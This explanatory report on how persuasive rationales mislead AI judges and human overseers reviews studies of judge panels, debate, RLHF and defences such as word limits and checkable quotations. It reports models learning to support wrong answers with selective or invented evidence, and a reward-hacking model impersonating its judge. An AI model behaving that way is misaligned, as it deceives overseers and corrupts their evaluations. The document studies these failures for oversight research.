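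Faithfulness is also harder to assess by reading. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three AI judges read explanations of why a request had been denied. When asked whether the stated reasons were true, they rated the more faithful explanation higher only 54–56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. When asked whether acting on the explanation would get the request allowed, the best judge rated a working explanation above one that didn't work 97% of the time, but the weakest did so only 67% of the time.

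## Persuasive rationales that carry no information

Suppose one of the other judges explains its score of 9 for the faulty median function like this (the text is again invented):

> The function follows the standard approach of sorting the input and selecting the middle element. The code is clean, efficient and idiomatic, and I am confident that it meets the specification.

This reads well, but a judge could write the same about a function that works. How far a rationale should change a reader's mind depends on its likelihood ratio:

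likelihood ratio = P(rationale | verdict right) / P(rationale | verdict wrong)

Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time, so the odds that its verdict is right are 7 to 3. If confident prose accompanies 60% of its right verdicts and 40% of its wrong ones, a reader who sees such prose multiplies those odds by the ratio of 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the chance that the verdict is right rises to 78%. If confident prose accompanies 60% of both, the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 70%.

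Readers swayed by such prose can lose a lot of accuracy. Five independent judges that are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 84% of the time. If persuasiveness is unrelated to truth, a reader who adopts the most persuasive judge's verdict does no better than picking a judge at random, and is right 70% of the time. The reader would match the majority's accuracy only if each right judge were about 2.6 times as likely as each wrong one to be the most persuasive. If each wrong judge is instead twice as likely as each right one, the reader's accuracy falls to 58%. The loss is smaller when the judges' errors are correlated.

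### People reading explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to read a language model's answers and explanations and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. The explanations began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". The team assigned these openings regardless of whether the answer was right, so they carried no information about accuracy, but readers still trusted the confident ones most.

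Readers trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is A". The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a reader gave a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one was 54% with long explanations and 57% with the bare statement. Guessing would give 50%.

By the same measure, the probability that a model assigned to its answer separated right answers from wrong ones 75–78% of the time, compared with 59–60% for people who read the model's ordinary explanation. Most of the readers were not experts, and the models are now old. But an overseer who replaced that probability with a reader's impression of the explanation would have lost accuracy.

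People can learn which source to distrust if they find out who was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant with a record of right answers persuaded them 67% of the time and one with a record of wrong answers 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the record made no detectable difference. True claims were more persuasive than false ones only when participants were already very confident in their own answer.

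Most overseers of AI judges are closer to the condition without feedback, since they use judges precisely because they don't know the right answers.

### AI judges reading explanations

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tested whether rhetoric misleads AI judges. For each question in a set built around common misconceptions, one model explained the right answer neutrally and another forcefully defended a wrong one. A judge from the same model family picked an answer and rated its confidence. Their main measure gives confident mistakes more weight:

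confidence-weighted override rate = total confidence in wrong choices / total confidence in all choices

For example, a judge that is wrong once with a confidence of 0.9 and right three times with a confidence of 0.5 is wrong 25% of the time, but its confidence-weighted error rate is 0.9/2.4 = 37.5%. The five models tested were small (3 to 14 billion parameters) and often chose the falsehood with high confidence. Most had their lowest rates when both texts had a limit of 90 to 120 words.

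The wrong answer never came with a neutral explanation, so this design can't distinguish judges swayed by rhetoric from judges that already had the misconception and would have chosen the wrong answer anyway.

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) solved this problem by keeping the answer fixed and changing only the explanation. Fourteen AI judges saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and accepted or rejected the answer. Of the 180 answers, 96 were wrong. Some explanations were plain justifications, some were step-by-step reasoning, and some used one of 41 persuasion techniques.

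| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberate persuasion | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The explanations made judges more willing to accept everything. Signal detection theory separates this willingness from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The ability is

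d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The willingness depends on the criterion c, which is half the sum of the same two terms, and a lower c means that the judge accepts more. Using the average rates in the table, plain explanations lower c from −0.46 to −0.84, while d′ hardly moves, from 0.54 to 0.61. Cai and colleagues calculated both for each judge separately and also found a clear shift in c but no clear change in d′. This is what one would expect if judges treated texts with a likelihood ratio near 1 as evidence.

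Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, because the judges also accepted more right answers, which offset most of the loss. An overseer who tracked only accuracy would hardly notice that the judges were missing more errors.

Extra rhetoric made little difference. Judges rejected wrong answers less often by about 15 points when the explanation used threats, which raters considered the most rhetorical technique, and by about 14 points when it packed in information, the least rhetorical one. Generic text with no specific support for the answer made judges slightly stricter. A filter for manipulative language would therefore miss much of the problem, since an ordinary, specific explanation is enough to make judges accept more wrong answers.

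Knowing the subject only partly protected the judges. They could answer 93% of the easy questions correctly by themselves, but persuasive explanations still reduced their rejection of planted wrong answers on those questions from 84% to 77%. Two of the fourteen judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers with explanations on the main set, though explanations misled Luna on a second set of images.

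*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) found a clearer difference between weak and strong judges. Each judge assessed 500 answers to factual questions, with and without seeing the reasoning of the model that wrote them. Only 23.2% of the answers were right. The last two columns show shares of the wrong and the right answers, recalculated from the published figures.

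| Judge | Correct verdicts | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2% → 33.2% | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% → 74.0% | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4% → 76.2% | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% → 84.0% | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can sometimes use the reasoning to spot errors. But the two judges that improved, Claude and DeepSeek, also rejected many more right answers, and a judge that rejected everything would have been correct 76.8% of the time on these questions. By the formula above, Claude's d′ fell from about 1.9 to 1.6 and DeepSeek's from 1.5 to 1.4. They may have become stricter without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On another set of questions, reading the reasoning lowered Claude's share of correct verdicts from 84.6% to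 78.4%.

In both of these experiments, the text came with the answer under review and not from another judge, but a meta-judge's task is similar.

### An opponent and quotations that can be checked

Persuasion can also help. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave judges questions about science-fiction stories that only the AI advisers could read. In a debate, two advisers argued for different answers over three rounds. In a consultancy, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question the adviser.

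| Help | AI judges' accuracy | Human judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The team then made the advisers more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to convince a judge. This raised the judges' accuracy in debates but lowered it in consultancies. Debaters were more persuasive when they were arguing for the right answer, and this advantage grew as they became more persuasive overall.

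Two features of the debates help explain this. Opponents had a reason to point out false or misleading claims, and a tool marked each quotation that matched the story word for word. Judges were told to trust only marked quotations. A debater could still quote selectively, but the opponent could supply the context. Consultants had the quotation tool too, so checkable quotations weren't enough by themselves. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), people made many of their mistakes in an earlier consultancy experiment because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

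A panel whose judges write separately falls between the two. If the judges disagree, the reader sees arguments for both sides, but no judge has rebutted the misleading ones. If they agree on a wrong verdict, the reader sees only arguments for that verdict, as if five consultants had argued for the same side.

Later tests of debate have had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used claims about little-known technologies, with no hidden text and about half the judges starting from a false belief. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Consultancy left it roughly unchanged, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Among AI judges without an assigned belief, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 72.3% to 47.5% for the small Gemma-3-4B.

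*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. A model proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge, which could see the whole problem, decided whether the solution was right. In three of five model pairings, hearing the critic as well as the proposer raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without checking it.

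With only five pairings, this could easily be a coincidence. But the study also found that one critique provided nearly all the benefit and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable, so a panel's overseer could get most of the value of an opponent from a single extra call to a capable critic.

### Rewarding rationales for convincing the reader

Training can make a feature of a rationale uninformative, as in the earlier bulleted-list example. Suppose 80% of rationales for right verdicts include a worked example, compared with 20% of those for wrong ones, giving a likelihood ratio of 4. If judges are rewarded for convincing the reader and learn to include a worked example in 80% of rationales for wrong verdicts too, the ratio falls to 1. The same could happen to the reasoning patterns that predicted accuracy in the ACE tournament, whose participants were not trying to persuade GPT-4o.

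*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence that training can make a model more persuasive without making it much more accurate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, usually with a second model predicting their ratings. After this training, human evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's answers, although the answers were hardly more often correct. Evaluators who had three minutes per question about a long story approved 65% of wrong answers after one version of the training, up from 41%. The model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

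In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious flaws in the training setup. The code had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions couldn't be answered from the remaining text, and the reward model never saw the stories. With full stories, a newer model and some other changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation.

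This weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. But the original setup still fairly represents an overseer who can't check rationales and so can reward them only for how they sound.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides more recent evidence of the same problem. RLHF raised the share of replies with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On a set of shopping conversations, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

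*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can learn to persuade an AI judge without being right, and that training it against an opponent reduces this. The researchers trained a Gemini model to write solutions to mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model deciding the reward. Without an opponent, the first model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained commentary that impersonated the judge or an opponent. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

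When the team also trained a critic that earned reward by convincing the judge that the solution was wrong, the judge stayed reliable much longer. The author's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and didn't collapse afterwards. But the critic was also learning to persuade. When the judge was too weak to solve the problems itself, the critic invented quotations and wrote in capital letters, and the judge often believed it. Letting the author reply made that judge more reliable.

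### Defences

Word limits have the best evidence behind them. In preliminary runs without a limit, Kenton and colleagues' critic wrote longer and longer texts and won nearly every time. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, though a critic can't always explain a subtle error in so few words. Khan and colleagues also limited the length of arguments, because their AI judges favoured longer ones. None of these experiments limited the rationales of a panel of judges, but this would be easy to try.

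Splitting a rationale into claims helps only if someone checks them. Kenton and colleagues required the lone author to write its solution in numbered steps, which led to lower peak accuracy and a rapid decline, but the judge still judged the solution as a whole. Marked quotations are a stronger version of this approach because a program checks them, so style can't affect the result. The program would also have caught the critic's invented quotations. However, it can confirm only that a quotation exists, not that it supports the verdict.

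A simpler version has the reader work out the answer before seeing anyone's argument. Cai and colleagues tested this on ten judges, along with an instruction to judge conservatively. Compared with persuasive explanations alone, answering first increased rejection of wrong answers by 13%, and the conservative instruction increased it by 25%. But the conservative instruction raised one judge's rejection rate by 22.7 percentage points and lowered another's by 1.0, so an overseer would have to test each model.

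The case for hiding vote counts rests on discussions in which judges could see them. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, Carro and colleagues found that judges in the minority changed their answers during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. Minority judges with the right answer gave in more often (26%) than those with the wrong answer (18%), but the reverse was true in panels of different models. Carro and colleagues didn't test discussions in which the judges couldn't see who held which view.

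Hiding the votes is also difficult, because anyone who reads five rationales can count the votes from the text. An overseer would have to remove the verdicts, merge repeated claims and present what is left as one list. Hiding the authors has a drawback too, because a judge's track record is useful evidence. The overseer can still use that record to set numerical weights while leaving names out of the text.

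The last defence is to keep the numerical result unless a checked claim overturns it. Suppose a panel of five gives yes-or-no verdicts, and its majority is right 83.7% of the time and wrong 16.3%. Reversing the verdict whenever a check confirms an objection improves accuracy only if checks confirm objections more than 0.837/0.163, or about 5.1, times as often when the majority is wrong as when it is right. If checks confirm an objection in 30% of the cases where the majority is wrong and 2% of the cases where it is right, accuracy rises to 87%. If the overseer instead reverses 30% of verdicts because of persuasive but uninformative text, accuracy falls to 63%.

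No experiment described here tests this exact rule. The closest is the forecasting supervisor that replaced the mean only when its own searches had made it confident, and its gain was too small to be sure of. The evidence is better for letting people read arguments but combining their conclusions by a vote. Carro and colleagues weighted human judges' votes by confidence and found that group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having the judges discuss the debate did not improve their individual accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

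The check also has to test the objection directly, for example by running the median function on a list of even length. Asking a second model to judge the objection is not enough, because the same fluent wording may influence its judgment too.
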